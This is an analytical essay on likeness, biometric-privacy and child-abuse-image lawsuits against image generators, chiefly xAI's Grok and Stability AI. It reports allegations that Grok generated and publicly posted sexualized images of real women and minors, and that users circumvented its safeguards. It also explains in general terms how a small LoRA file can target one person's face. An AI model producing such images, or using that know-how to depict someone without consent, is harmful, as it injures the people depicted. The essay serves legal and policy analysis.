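Illinois has a narrower law that is much easier for individuals to use in court. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 lets people sue a private company that collects a "scan of hand or face geometry" without their written consent, for $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it acted recklessly or intentionally. The Act excludes photographs, but in *Rivera v. Google* (2017) a federal judge held that it can cover a template made by measuring a face in a photograph.

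Ordinary training of an image generator doesn't seem to make a face template, because the generator, unlike a face recognition system, doesn't produce a separate list of numbers for each face. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that even the numbers Facebook had computed from a particular man's face fell outside Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, because they could not be used to identify him. Weights that hold only a trace of a photograph are even less like a template.

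The celebrity could argue that weights that can reproduce her face must contain its geometry in some form. A defendant could reply that a generator produces a face from a name, while the Act concerns identifying a person from her body. No court seems to have settled this for an image generator. Users of the portrait app Lensa alleged that its maker, Prisma Labs, had taken face geometry from the photographs they uploaded, but in 2023 a federal court in California sent the dispute to arbitration.

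The steps around training carry more risk under the Act than the weights do. A developer might run face recognition over the whole collection to limit each person's influence on the weights, or to find the pictures of someone who had asked for erasure. Either use would create face templates of everyone in the collection, including people who had made no request.

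## Likeness claims and images made from an uploaded photograph

Data protection law can apply to a company just for storing information about a person, but likeness law usually applies only when somebody uses or publishes a depiction of them. A person can therefore win a likeness claim without showing that a model contains anything of them, and showing that it does may not be enough to win.

### What likeness law protects

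In the United States, the right of publicity gives people some control over commercial uses of their name, face and voice. Many European countries recognize broader personality rights, which can stop a recognizable depiction even if nobody profits from it. Section 3344 of California's Civil Code forbids knowingly using a person's photograph, voice or likeness without consent "on or in products", or to advertise or sell them. The person can recover the greater of $750 or their actual losses, plus the profits from the use.

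These rights can apply even if nobody copied a recording or a photograph. In 1988 a federal appeals court let the singer Bette Midler sue Ford over an advertisement in which one of her former backing singers imitated her voice. Her claim did not depend on whether the imitator owned any recordings of her. Four years later the same court let Vanna White, a game show host, sue Samsung over an advertisement that showed a robot in a blonde wig and evening gown.

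A celebrity usually has the most to gain from such a claim, because her face has a market price. A private person has the same right in California, but her losses are often small and she may struggle to show that a company used her face for trade. If a shop owner asks an image model for a picture of a blue T-shirt and advertises with a result that shows the woman with the much-copied photograph, he has used her likeness without knowing it. California's statute requires knowing use, but the state's older judge-made right does not. The training data makes no difference to the claim of someone whose photograph was used in training once or not at all.

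### How a model works from a supplied photograph

The simplest way to depict someone from an uploaded photograph is to add static to the photograph and have an ordinary diffusion model remove it under a new prompt. At $a_t=0.5$ the mixture is about 0.71 of the photograph plus 0.71 of the static, which keeps the pose and the rough shape of the face. Less static preserves more of the face but also more of the clothes, while more static lets the model change both.

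Editing models avoid this compromise by taking the photograph as a separate input. A developer trains one on many examples, each made up of a picture, an instruction such as "put her in a raincoat", and the edited result. The training program adds static to the edited result and adjusts the weights to reduce

$$\lVert\varepsilon-\hat\varepsilon_\theta(x',t,c,u)\rVert^2$$

This is the ordinary training error with one addition, the original picture $u$. Here $\hat\varepsilon_\theta$ is the network's estimate of the static, $c$ is the instruction, and $\varepsilon$, $x'$ and $t$ are as before.

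The original and the result in each example show the same person, but different examples show different people. The network can therefore reduce its error more by learning to carry a face over from $u$ than by memorizing every training face. It can then do the same with the face of someone who was not in the training data.

Models that build a picture piece by piece can also work this way. The supplied photograph comes first in the sequence, and the network predicts the edited picture from it. According to Lieff Cabraser's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), xAI described Aurora, the image model it added to Grok in December 2024, as a model of this general type, trained on billions of examples from the internet.

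Editing an uploaded photograph adds nothing from it to the weights unless the company later trains on the upload or the edited image. Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says* reports that a plaintiff who sued in August 2026 alleges that xAI uses Grok's outputs for training.

### Thirty-three bits, and what they leave out

Singling out one person among 8 billion takes

$$\log_2 8{,}000{,}000{,}000\approx 32.9\ \text{bits}$$

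A 100-kilobyte photograph holds 800,000 bits, about 24,000 times the 33 bits needed to single out one of 8 billion people. Most of those bits describe the background, clothes and lighting, so the comparison overstates how much the photograph reveals about the person. A face match with a false match rate of 1 in 100,000 narrows 8 billion people to about 80,000, which takes only 17 bits. But a sharp photograph also shows moles, scars, ears and the set of the teeth, and an editing model can carry all of these over, so the user has supplied enough detail for her friends to recognize her.

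The 33-bit figure has a limit, however. A ten-digit number could also single out anyone alive, and it would tell a model nothing about what that person looks like. A name works in much the same way. To find out where a face came from, one has to ask how much the input reveals about her appearance:

$$I(F;O)\le I(F;U)+I(F;\theta\mid U)$$

$F$ is her face, $O$ is the output, $U$ is everything the user supplied and $\theta$ is the weights. The left side measures how much the output reveals about her face. It can't exceed what the user's input reveals plus what the weights add. If the user supplies a photograph of a woman who was never in the training data, the last term is roughly zero, and everything true about her in the picture came from the user. If the user supplies only a name, the first term covers little more than a likely gender, age and ethnicity, so an accurate face has to come from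 the weights.

When someone uses an editing model to undress a woman in a photograph, the model invents most of the body in the result. It fits a plausible body to her face and pose, using what it learned from pictures of other people. The picture can still humiliate her, even though the weights supplied no information about her body.

The formula describes a model on its own, but a commercial product may also use other sources. If a user types a person's name and the product searches the web for her photograph before drawing her, the face came from the search, not from the user or the weights. Jess Asato, a British member of parliament who is suing xAI over sexual images of her, said in a statement that the company rewrote users' requests to add graphic details and "pulled images from across the internet", according to Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over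 Grok Images Suit* (2026). She could have meant that the company collected training data or that it fetched pictures on request, and only its records can show which. A test that enters a name into a chatbot is therefore weaker evidence about the weights than the same test on a downloaded model.

### What the plaintiffs in the xAI suits allege

Two groups of plaintiffs brought proposed class actions against xAI in early 2026 over photographs that Grok had altered. Neither complaint's factual account alleges that xAI trained Grok on the plaintiffs' own pictures.

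The South Carolina woman who brought the January suit posted a photograph of herself, fully clothed, on X on 2 January. The next morning she found that Grok had used it to make a picture of her in a revealing bikini and had posted that picture publicly. It stayed up for three days and more than a hundred people saw it, according to Berger Montague's *Class Action Complaint* (2026). Grok made the picture within a day of her post, so her photograph is very unlikely to have helped train the model. Her claim does not depend on whether older photographs of her were in the training data.

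Her lawyers' allegation about training data concerns sexual images in general. They write that OpenAI and Google filter such images out, that xAI did not use the industry's standard filtering, and that if it had, "the deepfakes would never have been created". This is plausible for nudity, because a model trained on few naked bodies will probably draw them badly. It is less convincing for the plaintiff's own picture, because a filter for sexual content would probably leave in plenty of beach photographs, and a model can learn from those what a bikini looks like. Blocking the request or checking the output, which the lawyers say xAI also failed to do properly, would have been more reliable.

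In the March suit, three plaintiffs from Tennessee allege that a perpetrator used an app built on Grok to turn ordinary photographs of them as minors into sexual images. The originals included a yearbook portrait and pictures from a school homecoming and a beach. Their law firm, Lieff Cabraser, says the uploaded pictures were lawful and became unlawful only when Grok altered them.

The firm describes the model less accurately, since weights are not a database of pictures. It refers to a neural network "storing billions of files depicting other content" and to "image databases" on xAI's servers. The word "other" is accurate, though, because on the lawyers' account the girl's face comes from the upload and only the sexual content comes from the model.

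They also allege that developers cannot stop a model from combining what it learned from pictures of children with what it learned from sexual pictures of adults, and so must block all sexual output. If they are right, the danger comes from general knowledge in the weights, and every child is equally at risk, whether or not her photograph was in the training data. The count for possessing CSAM also concerns the finished images on xAI's servers, not the weights.

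The two proposed classes fit this account because a person with no photograph in the training data could belong to either. The January class covers people in the United States whom Grok depicted in sexualized or revealing deepfakes without their consent, and the March class covers people whose real childhood images Grok altered into sexualized ones.

Both groups also sue under section 3344. They allege that xAI used their likenesses to advertise or sell Grok, not that their likenesses are "in" the product. This theory fits the January facts better than the March ones. In January, Grok posted its pictures publicly during a period of free access, which the lawyers compare to a free trial that led to paid subscriptions. xAI could reply that a user chose the photograph and that the company never picked anyone's face to promote anything. In the March case, the perpetrator made the images privately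 through another company's app, so they are harder to see as advertising for Grok.

The January plaintiffs amended their complaint on 1 May (MLex, *X.AI faces amended US claims over Grok deepfakes*, 2026). There are now four, including a man who had posted a shirtless photograph and a woman who alleges that her father used Grok to alter pictures of her as a minor (KQED, *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*, 2026). On 30 July the judge let them keep their names secret (Kim, *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*, 2026), and in late September he refused to pause the case or move it to Texas (Law360, *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*). These rulings don't address whether xAI misused anyone's likeness. The March suit gained two plaintiffs and a second defendant, Stability AI, in July (Michigan Public, 2026).

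### A file made to hold one face

Fine-tuning on one person is the opposite case. Someone who wants endless pictures of a colleague can train a LoRA on a few photographs of her and attach it to a public model. For each table of weights $W$ that it changes, the LoRA stores two thin tables whose product is the change:

$$W'=W+BA$$

If $W$ has 768 rows and 768 columns, it holds 589,824 numbers. In a common small setting, $B$ has four columns and $A$ has four rows, so together they hold 6,144 numbers, about 1 percent as many. The whole file may be only a few megabytes. Its maker usually trains it to associate the face with a made-up word, so that typing the word produces images of her.

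The made-up word contains no information about her appearance, so the face must come from the weights. The LoRA file is easy to add and remove, so a researcher can check this by running the same prompt from the same static with and without it. If the colleague appears in the first picture and a stranger in the second, the likeness came from the file. Nobody can run this test for one person in an ordinary model without retraining the model.

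A technique called textual inversion can do something similar with an even smaller file. The user leaves the model's weights unchanged and searches for a new "word" that makes the model draw a chosen subject. In early versions of Stable Diffusion, this word is a list of 768 numbers that takes up about 3 kilobytes. That is nearly 25,000 bits, more than enough to describe a face to a model that already represents faces in general. The list holds the likeness but needs the model's general knowledge to produce an image, much as a JPEG needs a program to decode it.

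A file trained on images of one person is therefore the best candidate for a model that contains an individual, and its maker can't claim to have built a general-purpose image generator.

### "It can produce my likeness, so it contains my likeness"

People who find themselves in a generated picture often reason as follows:

1. The model can produce a recognizable likeness of me.
2. A model can produce only what it already contains.
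3. Therefore the model contains my likeness.

The first premise is true of almost anyone if the user may supply a photograph, but the second is false. Someone can draw any face with a pencil, though the pencil contains no faces. A photocopier reproduces a face more exactly than most artists could, yet it held nothing of the face before someone put a photograph on the glass.

The comparison between a model and a pencil is a good reply to a likeness claim based on an uploaded photograph, but not to one based on a name. An artist who draws Jodie Foster in pencil has to know what she looks like. When a user who has never seen her types her name and a model draws her, the information about her face comes from the model.

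The second premise can be repaired by limiting it to inputs that do not reveal the person's appearance. If a model produces a recognizable likeness of someone from such an input, then information about her appearance is in the model, unless the likeness is a lucky guess, which the comparison with other names is meant to rule out. The first premise must then be that the model can produce her likeness from such an input, which is probably true of the celebrity and the colleague with a LoRA, and false of most private people.

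A claimant might argue that the weights must have contained knowledge of her because an editing model, unlike a photocopier, can take one photograph of her looking at the camera and show her in profile, laughing or ten years older. Trying the same edits on people who were in the training data and people who were not would test this. If the profiles are equally accurate for both groups, the model is inferring them from the photograph and from what it learned about faces in general. If they are more accurate for people in the training data, the weights held something extra about those people.

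If she insists on the broad meaning, in which a model contains whatever it can be made to produce, then the model contains everyone, and deleting her photographs would not remove her from it.

The pencil comparison is still not a good defence to a likeness claim, because pencil makers do not draw pictures on request and publish them. The plaintiffs in the March suit stress that the user controls none of the steps after the prompt and that the work happens on xAI's servers. In Asato's case, the company argues that it did not determine the content of users' prompts, and that reasonable viewers would see the images it left online as fictitious. These two arguments concern responsibility and privacy, and a court could reject both while accepting that the weights contain nothing of her.

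### Rulings on voices and face swaps

The leading ruling on AI and likeness so far, *Lehrman v. Lovo*, concerns voices. The voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage allege that they sold recordings through the freelance site Fiverr to buyers who promised limited uses, and that Lovo, an AI company, then offered its customers synthetic versions of their voices under invented names. In July 2025 a federal judge in New York let them pursue claims for breach of contract, deceptive business practices and violation of the state's likeness law, which he held could cover a digital clone of a voice.

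The judge dismissed the plaintiffs' copyright claim over training because they had not explained how the training infringed their rights. He also held that copyright in a recording does not extend to new recordings that merely imitate the voice. The likeness claim survived because Lovo sold the use of the voices, so the judge did not need to decide what its model stored. The facts still resemble the one-person file more than the general image generator, since each clone was a product made to speak in one person's voice.

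The 2023 California case *Young v. NeoCortext* involved Reface, an app that puts the user's face on a celebrity's body. Kyland Young, a reality television contestant, objected that the company used his image to sell subscriptions, and a federal judge let his claim under section 3344 proceed. The user uploaded the face, while Young's image came from the app's catalogue of clips, so nobody had to establish whether any weights contained him.

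In August 2025 a Berlin court ordered a YouTuber to pay a licence fee for narrating videos with an AI imitation of Manfred Lehmann, the German voice of Bruce Willis. The YouTuber was liable for using the voice, regardless of who had trained the software. No court seems to have ruled that a general model infringes a person's likeness rights merely because its weights can produce that person's face.

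### Whether digital replica laws cover the model

A digital replica is a realistic computer-generated imitation of a real person's face or voice. Most new laws and bills on replicas deal with sharing them.

| Law or bill | What it mainly targets | Does it cover a model? |
|---|---|---|
| Danish government proposal, 2025 | Sharing realistic imitations of anyone's appearance or voice without consent | No |
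| US Take It Down Act, 2025 | Publishing intimate images without consent, including deepfakes | No |
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act, 2024 | Unauthorized use of a person's voice or likeness | Yes, if its primary purpose or function is to produce someone's likeness without permission |
| US NO FAKES bill, 2025 version | Making unauthorized digital replicas available to the public | Yes, if its designer made it primarily to replicate specific people without permission |

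The Danish proposal would amend the country's copyright act, but the new right would belong to the person depicted, not the photographer. It would protect private people as well as performers, with exceptions for satire and parody. A company that kept a model able to draw a person would not infringe that person's right until somebody shared a picture the model had made of them.

The provisions on tools in Tennessee's law and the NO FAKES bill depend on a tool's purpose, regardless of what its weights contain. They fit a LoRA of a colleague very well but fit Stable Diffusion badly, because although it can draw hundreds of celebrities by name, drawing any one of them is not its main purpose. A company could violate either measure with a product that stored no face, if it designed the product to find photographs of one actress online and edit them.

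Minnesota has banned software that undresses people in pictures. Three days before the law took effect on 1 August 2026, xAI asked a federal court to block it, and the judge refused to issue an emergency order doing so. Because the law bans a function, it protects people with no photographs in the training data as fully as it protects celebrities, which a rule about stored likenesses could not do.

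Protecting one named person is harder. Asato wants the court to order permanent technical measures that would stop Grok from making manipulated images of her. Retraining the model without her pictures would not achieve this, because any user could still upload one. The company could instead compare every upload and output with her face, but it would then have to keep a template of her face.

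## Claims by abuse survivors about models trained on their images

A company can use a face template to recognize a person it should not depict, and child protection organizations use a similar method for pictures. When they confirm that a file is child sexual abuse material (CSAM), they compute a hash from it, a short string of characters that identifies it. A company can compare its own files with a list of these hashes without anyone looking at a picture. A lawsuit over what an AI company trained on now involves such hashes.

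### The suit against xAI of August 2026

On 26 August 2026 a survivor suing as Jane Doe 1 filed a proposed class action against xAI in the federal court in San José. Images of her abuse have circulated online for about 20 years. Daily Journal's *Survivor says xAI trained Grok on her childhood abuse images* (2026) reports her allegation that xAI trained Grok on CSAM and then on pictures Grok had generated, which could create a cycle. Gizmodo's *Grok Not Only Generates Child Porn but Was Also Trained On It* reports that this is the first suit to accuse xAI of this.

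Her lawyers give little detail to support the training claim. They assert that xAI's dataset included abuse images of her with well-known hash values, but they don't explain how they know. They also point out that xAI's policy allows training on public posts on X and Grok's own outputs, but xAI may have filtered those posts or left them out of a particular training run. The lack of detail is not surprising this early in a case, since the plaintiff doesn't have xAI's training data.

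According to the Irish Examiner, her lawyers say the Canadian Centre for Child Protection used the images' fingerprints to identify AI-generated abuse images of her on X. One of the lawyers, Margaret Mabie, said the link to a known series proves that the pictures show a real and identifiable person. If Mabie is right, the link establishes whom the pictures depict, but not where Grok got her likeness. The complaint's phrase "Using real images of Plaintiff" could refer either to training on the images or to uploading them.

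CyberScoop describes the hash claim differently, as an allegation that her hash values have shown up in pictures made with Grok. A match in the training data would show that xAI had collected her picture. Hashes designed for pictures tolerate small changes such as resizing but only match pictures close to the original, so a match on an output would show that the output was a near-copy or a light alteration of her picture. Grok could have produced such an output from its weights or from a picture that a user uploaded.

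The lawyers write that the influence of any abuse images used in training "likely will persist and contribute to future abusive outputs". They do not assert in this statement that such images were used, that the weights store her pictures, or that anyone could recover one. In their press release, they more bluntly accuse xAI of "knowingly training its models" on images of her abuse.

AFP reports that Doe seeks damages under Masha's Law, a federal statute that lets victims of child pornography offences recover at least $150,000 per violation. At one violation per person, that would be at least $150 million for every thousand class members. She also asks the court to order xAI to destroy the illegal material it holds, including any Grok-generated images it could use for training. Press accounts do not mention a request to destroy the model.

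Neither xAI nor its parent company, SpaceX, responded to reporters' requests for comment on the suit. In January, Musk had written that he was aware of "literally zero" naked underage images made by Grok. xAI has since gone to court against users. *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible for what* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the first such case, brought in July, was against a South Carolina man. According to the Irish Examiner, xAI also wants two men who face criminal charges to pay the costs of suits their victims have filed against it. xAI's claims against users concern who is responsible for outputs and don't answer the allegation about training.

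### What other plaintiffs allege about the models

The lawyers who brought the March suit over uploaded photographs amended it in July to add Stability AI. The plaintiffs' firm, Lieff Cabraser, alleges that Stability trained early versions of its models on "a dataset known to contain CSAM". This allegation is about the dataset as a whole, not about whether the plaintiffs' pictures were in it or whether the weights kept any picture from it.

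The new class, against Stability, doesn't depend on training data either. It covers people whose real childhood images were used to produce sexually explicit content in an app built on Stability's models. NPR's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* reports that Stability became a defendant because of the original three plaintiffs' claims. Their lawyers now allege that the app on the perpetrator's phone relied on Stability's tools, while the March complaint had traced it to Grok. Evidently, even identifying which company's weights produced a picture is hard from the picture alone. Neither company commented to NPR.

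Oregon and Virginia sued xAI, by then renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence, and related companies on 23 November 2026. Both states rely on consumer protection law, and their reported allegations concern safeguards and marketing rather than training images. Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, accuses SpaceX of having "knowingly designed a product without the obviously necessary safeguards in place", according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok* (2026). Virginia alleges in its complaint that "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature", as quoted in OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk's AI chatbot harmed consumers, Oregon and Virginia* (2026).

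Oregon's lawyers cite an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, some 23,000 of which appeared to depict children. The group examined a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images, so the figure of 23,000 implies roughly 100 such images in the sample:

$$20{,}000\times\frac{23{,}000}{4{,}600{,}000}=100$$

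Accounting for sampling error alone, the true number would be between about 18,500 and 27,500. The estimate is evidence about what Grok produced. If the March plaintiffs' lawyers are right that a model can make such images by combining what it learned from lawful pictures, such an image doesn't show that the training data contained CSAM.

The company replied that the people responsible had broken its terms and worked to get around its safeguards, which screen every request and every output. The statement, which Silverman (2026) gives at length in *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*, does not mention training data.

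No court seems to have ruled on whether Grok was trained on CSAM or whether weights can contain it. The judge in the January suit has decided only procedural points.

In London, Getty tried to add the term "child sexual abuse material" to its pleadings against Stability, which included a claim that the model's outputs tarnished its trade marks. The High Court refused on the first day of the trial, and the Court of Appeal dismissed Getty's challenge on 16 June 2025. Hersey (2025) reports in *Getty, Stability AI to see UK trial resume as Getty loses CSAM* that the appeal judges relied mainly on case management decisions dating back to April. The ruling is therefore no evidence either way about Stability's training data or what its model can produce.

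### What researchers found in LAION-5B

The best public evidence that CSAM has reached training data concerns LAION-5B, a list of 5.85 billion web links with captions from which Stability drew its training pictures. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that some of the links led to CSAM. Automated tools compared the linked pictures with hashes of known material, so nobody on the research team had to view them. Thiel counted 3,226 suspected entries, and outside bodies, including the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, helped confirm 1,008 of them.

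That is about one suspected entry in 1.8 million, and the real number was probably higher because many links had stopped working by 2023 and hash lists cover only material that someone has already reported. LAION withdrew the dataset, then released a cleaned version in August 2024 with 2,236 links removed.

The finding shows that a developer who downloaded the whole collection would almost certainly have held illegal pictures. It doesn't show that a given model was trained on them, because developers used different parts of the collection at different times and filtered them differently. Stability has said that it trained on a filtered subset. No public information indicates that xAI used LAION-5B, so the finding doesn't support Doe's claim about Grok.

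Thiel also did not test whether any model had memorized the pictures. He thought they probably influenced models trained on them somewhat, though perhaps not dramatically beyond what a model could do by combining other concepts. He was more worried about repeated copies of the same picture, because they could reinforce a particular victim's likeness. The extraction experiments support that concern, since most of the images researchers recovered from Stable Diffusion had many near-duplicates.

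The plaintiffs allege that Stability used a dataset "known" to contain CSAM, but Stable Diffusion was first released publicly 16 months before Thiel's report. They would need other evidence that the company knew before it trained those models, although the report bears on any decision to keep distributing them afterwards.

### The argument about the weights

A survivor could make the following argument about the weights, which goes further than anything Doe's lawyers are reported to have written.

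1. Images of her abuse were in the training data.
2. Those images persist in the weights.
3. The model's outputs depict her.
4. Anyone who keeps or shares the model therefore continues the injury.

| Premise | What the weights must contain | What would prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Her images were in the training data | Nothing | A hash match among the files used in a particular training run |
| They persist in the weights | A recoverable copy, or only influence, depending on what "persist" means | Extraction for a copy, or training with and without the images for influence |
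| Outputs depict her | Nothing, if a user supplied her picture. Otherwise a copy or information about her appearance | Identification by experts who know the series, with a record of what the user supplied |
| Keeping or sharing the model continues the injury | Probably a recoverable copy, on the courts' existing reasoning | Proof of the copy, and a ruling that weights count as a record of the abuse |

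The argument's weak point is the word "persist", which could mean influence or a recoverable copy. If it means influence, the second premise follows almost automatically from the first, since nearly every training picture changes the weights a little. But influence too small to detect doesn't give anyone access to a picture of her. If it means a recoverable copy, keeping the weights is much more like keeping the picture, but a hash match in the training data doesn't prove that such a copy exists. The argument fails if it establishes only influence and then relies on there being a recoverable copy.

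The third premise doesn't solve this problem, because people who want new images of a known victim may start from existing ones. Pictures of her could therefore appear whether or not xAI had trained on her images. These pictures are only weak evidence about training unless the company's records show that the user supplied no picture of her.

A survivor whose images have circulated for two decades most resembles the private person with one much-copied photograph. CyberScoop reports that police submissions to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for such reports, have included hundreds of thousands of files from Doe's case. But that figure counts copies held by police, and there could be none in any training set. A survivor with a single picture in a dataset like LAION-5B is more like the private person whose photograph was used once. The plaintiffs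 in the July suit could have had no photographs in the training data.

### Continuing injury in the Supreme Court

The last premise draws on US Supreme Court decisions. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Court upheld a ban on distributing child pornography, reasoning that the pictures are "a permanent record" of the abuse and that circulating them harms the child further. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), the Court extended this reasoning to private possession because the pictures' continued existence haunts the victim.

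If someone can recover an abuse image from a model, *Ferber* and *Osborne* seem to apply, because the weights would preserve a viewable record of the abuse and posting them would circulate it. Federal law treats stored data as a picture if it is "capable of conversion into a visual image". Read without limits, those words would cover every image generator, since almost any image can be produced with some input. A sensible reading would require the image's detail to come from the weights rather than from the user.

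If the weights hold only a trace, the reasoning is harder to apply, because possessing the file doesn't let anyone see the abuse. A survivor could still object to the trace, but a court would have to extend the doctrine from records of abuse to things made using those records.

*Paroline v. United States* (2014) offers some support for that extension. Doyle Paroline had two pictures of a woman whose images thousands of people had seen, and she sought nearly $3.4 million from him. Nobody could show that her losses would have been smaller if he had never had the pictures. The Court held that he still owed restitution that reflected his relative role in causing her losses. Congress later set a minimum of $3,000 per defendant.

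Measuring influence raises a similar difficulty, because removing one copy of a photograph changes nothing while the others remain. A developer who says that one survivor's pictures made no measurable difference among billions is arguing much as Paroline did, and his case suggests that a court needn't accept this as a complete defence to having used the pictures. But the offenders in *Paroline* had all kept pictures of the victim's abuse. Someone who downloads weights with an undetectable trace of such pictures has done something different, and *Paroline* gives no reason to treat that person as another viewer.

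In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Court also struck down a ban on purely virtual images, partly because making them involved no victim. It left in place a separate provision on altered pictures of identifiable children, observing that these affect real children's interests and are closer to the images in *Ferber*. Generated pictures of Doe would fall into this second category. A prosecutor might argue that any output of a model trained on CSAM involves victims, even if it depicts nobody real. That argument requires only that the abuse images influenced the output. If courts accepted it, one abuse image in a training set could mean that every sexual image the model later made involved a victim, however little the abuse image contributed.

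### Harms that do not depend on the weights

A company that collects a survivor's abuse images and trains on them has copied and processed a record of her abuse for profit. That wrong is complete when training ends, even if the company then deletes the weights or the images had no measurable effect on them. Masha's Law fits this harm well because the offences it covers include knowingly possessing such images, and having the files on a company's servers is enough for possession. Proving that the company knew is harder. A company that scraped billions of pictures may say it didn't know what was among them, and a plaintiff would answer that it could have checked them against hash lists of known abuse images.

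A new depiction injures the person it shows, regardless of where her face came from. Federal law covers a picture altered to show an identifiable child, including an adult "whose image as a minor was used in creating" it. A photograph uploaded to the model plainly meets that description. It is uncertain whether a training photograph does, because if any influence counted as use, the images of everyone in the training data would have been used in creating every output. The statute also requires that the person be recognizable, which excludes most people in the training data.

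In the March complaint, the lawyers write of a child that "her identifying features will now forever be attached to a video" (quoted in Law360's *Grok Makes Child Abuse Images For XAI's Profit, Victims Say*). This description of lasting harm doesn't rely on anything in the weights. The harm comes from the video file, which other people can copy and which would remain if the model were deleted.

Knowing that her images were used can itself injure a survivor. In *Paroline* the Court gave weight to the victim's knowledge that strangers were still viewing her abuse. Doe already receives official notices when images of her surface, and learning that a company had built a product with them could plausibly cause further distress. This harm requires that her images were in the training data, or at least good reason to believe they were, but it does not depend on whether the weights contain them.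 An assurance that no one can extract her pictures might lessen her fear of new copies, but the company would still have used them.

### Proof without extraction

Extraction is the usual way to show that weights hold a picture, but it is not an acceptable test here because a successful extraction would create a new copy of an abuse image. US federal law has no general research exception for knowingly producing or possessing such images, and a survivor who sues has not agreed to the creation of more. In November 2025 the UK government proposed letting authorized testers check whether models can produce child sexual abuse material. That would test a model's general ability, which is different from trying to recover a real person's abuse images.

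A hash check of the training data can settle the first premise. An expert working under a court order would compare the hashes of xAI's training files with the hashes of the files in Doe's series and record which files matched, how many copies there were and which training runs used them. No one needs to open the files to compare hashes, but someone who may lawfully view them would have to confirm doubtful matches. If a hash wrongly matched one file in a billion, a collection of 5 billion would produce about five false matches, so a body such as NCMEC should verify any match that the case depends on.

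The check would miss pictures that differ too much from the listed originals. It would also miss new pictures of Doe that Grok had made and xAI had then trained on, unless the expert added hashes of those. The check can be done only if the data, or a record of its hashes, still exists. Doe wants the illegal material destroyed, but if xAI destroyed it before anyone recorded the hashes, the best evidence that it trained on her images would be lost.

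An audit of requests could show where the likeness in an output came from. For each picture that experts have identified as depicting a survivor, the auditor would check whether the request used an uploaded image, a picture fetched from elsewhere, or text alone. xAI appears to keep some of these records. Lieff Cabraser alleges that when the company reported one perpetrator to NCMEC, it sent the original, lawful photograph but left out the pictures Grok had made from it. Courts can order companies to hand over such records, as a New York court did when it ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million anonymized chat logs in the copyright cases.

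A body that is legally allowed to hold the images could also run a membership inference test, which can measure the model's error on a known picture without generating a new one. Such tests have performed poorly on large models, so a result could support a hash match but not replace it.

To find out whether a recoverable copy is likely, experts could test harmless stand-ins. Suppose the hash check finds 50 copies of one abuse image. The experts would choose 300 ordinary pictures that also appear about 50 times in the same data, with similarly uninformative captions, and try to extract those. If none comes back, they can say with 95 percent confidence that the recovery rate $p$ for such pictures is below about 1 percent:

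$$(1-p)^{300}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx 0.01$$

If 30 stand-ins are recovered, the rate is about 10 percent, which wouldn't meet the civil standard of more likely than not, but 200 would be enough. The reliability of the result depends on how closely the stand-ins match the abuse image. Pictures with few close neighbours seem easier to memorize, so the stand-ins should have as few as the abuse image does. The body that holds the originals could measure this and share only the scores.

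The same approach could work before a case begins. A developer could plant pictures of consenting adult volunteers in its training data, in varying numbers of copies, and publish how many anyone can recover from the model. A court would then have a recovery rate for the model in the case instead of one measured on Stable Diffusion 1.4, though the test would not tell a survivor whether her own image was in the data.

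### Whether destroying the model fits the harm

Doe is reported to have asked only for the images to be destroyed, not the model. Destroying the images directly addresses the harm of possession. But if the weights hold a recoverable copy, deleting the training files leaves that copy in place, and the reasoning for destroying the pictures would also apply to the weights. Editing the weights might be enough, but only if a determined search still couldn't recover the picture, which many published methods have failed to ensure.

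If the images influenced the weights but are not contained in them, a better argument for destroying the model is that a company should not keep what it gained from a wrong. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission settled with Everalbum, a company that had used customers' pictures from its photo storage app to develop face recognition without proper consent. The settlement required Everalbum to delete both the pictures and the models built with them, and the Commission did not need to show that any face was stored in the models.

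This remedy is hard to apply proportionately to a large image generator. If one training picture in two million was unlawful, destroying the model would also destroy everything it learned from the rest. A court may think that justified for some abuse images, particularly if the company knew about them. It could also order the company to hand over what it earned. *Oregon sues Musk company over tool on X that can make sexualized* (Nanguneri, 2026) reports that Oregon wants the company to give up any profits it made from the tool, a remedy that requires no finding about the weights.

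Destroying a model is a poor remedy for new depictions made from uploaded photographs, because a replacement trained without abuse images could still produce them. Leaving all sexual images out of training, or blocking the requests and outputs, would help more. Stability reportedly filtered explicit content out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2, and NPR cites university researchers who found that a later version produced a higher proportion of such content. Their comparison supports the July plaintiffs' view that a developer can reduce the risk by its choice of data, though the versions may have differed in other ways.

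Destroying the model can't undo a company's use of a survivor's images, but it might still matter to her that the company no longer profits from them. A court could have an independent expert confirm the deletion so that she doesn't have to rely on the company's word. Deletion is feasible for Grok if xAI alone holds the weights. Stability, however, published the weights of its early models, and an order against the company would not affect the copies that other people have downloaded.
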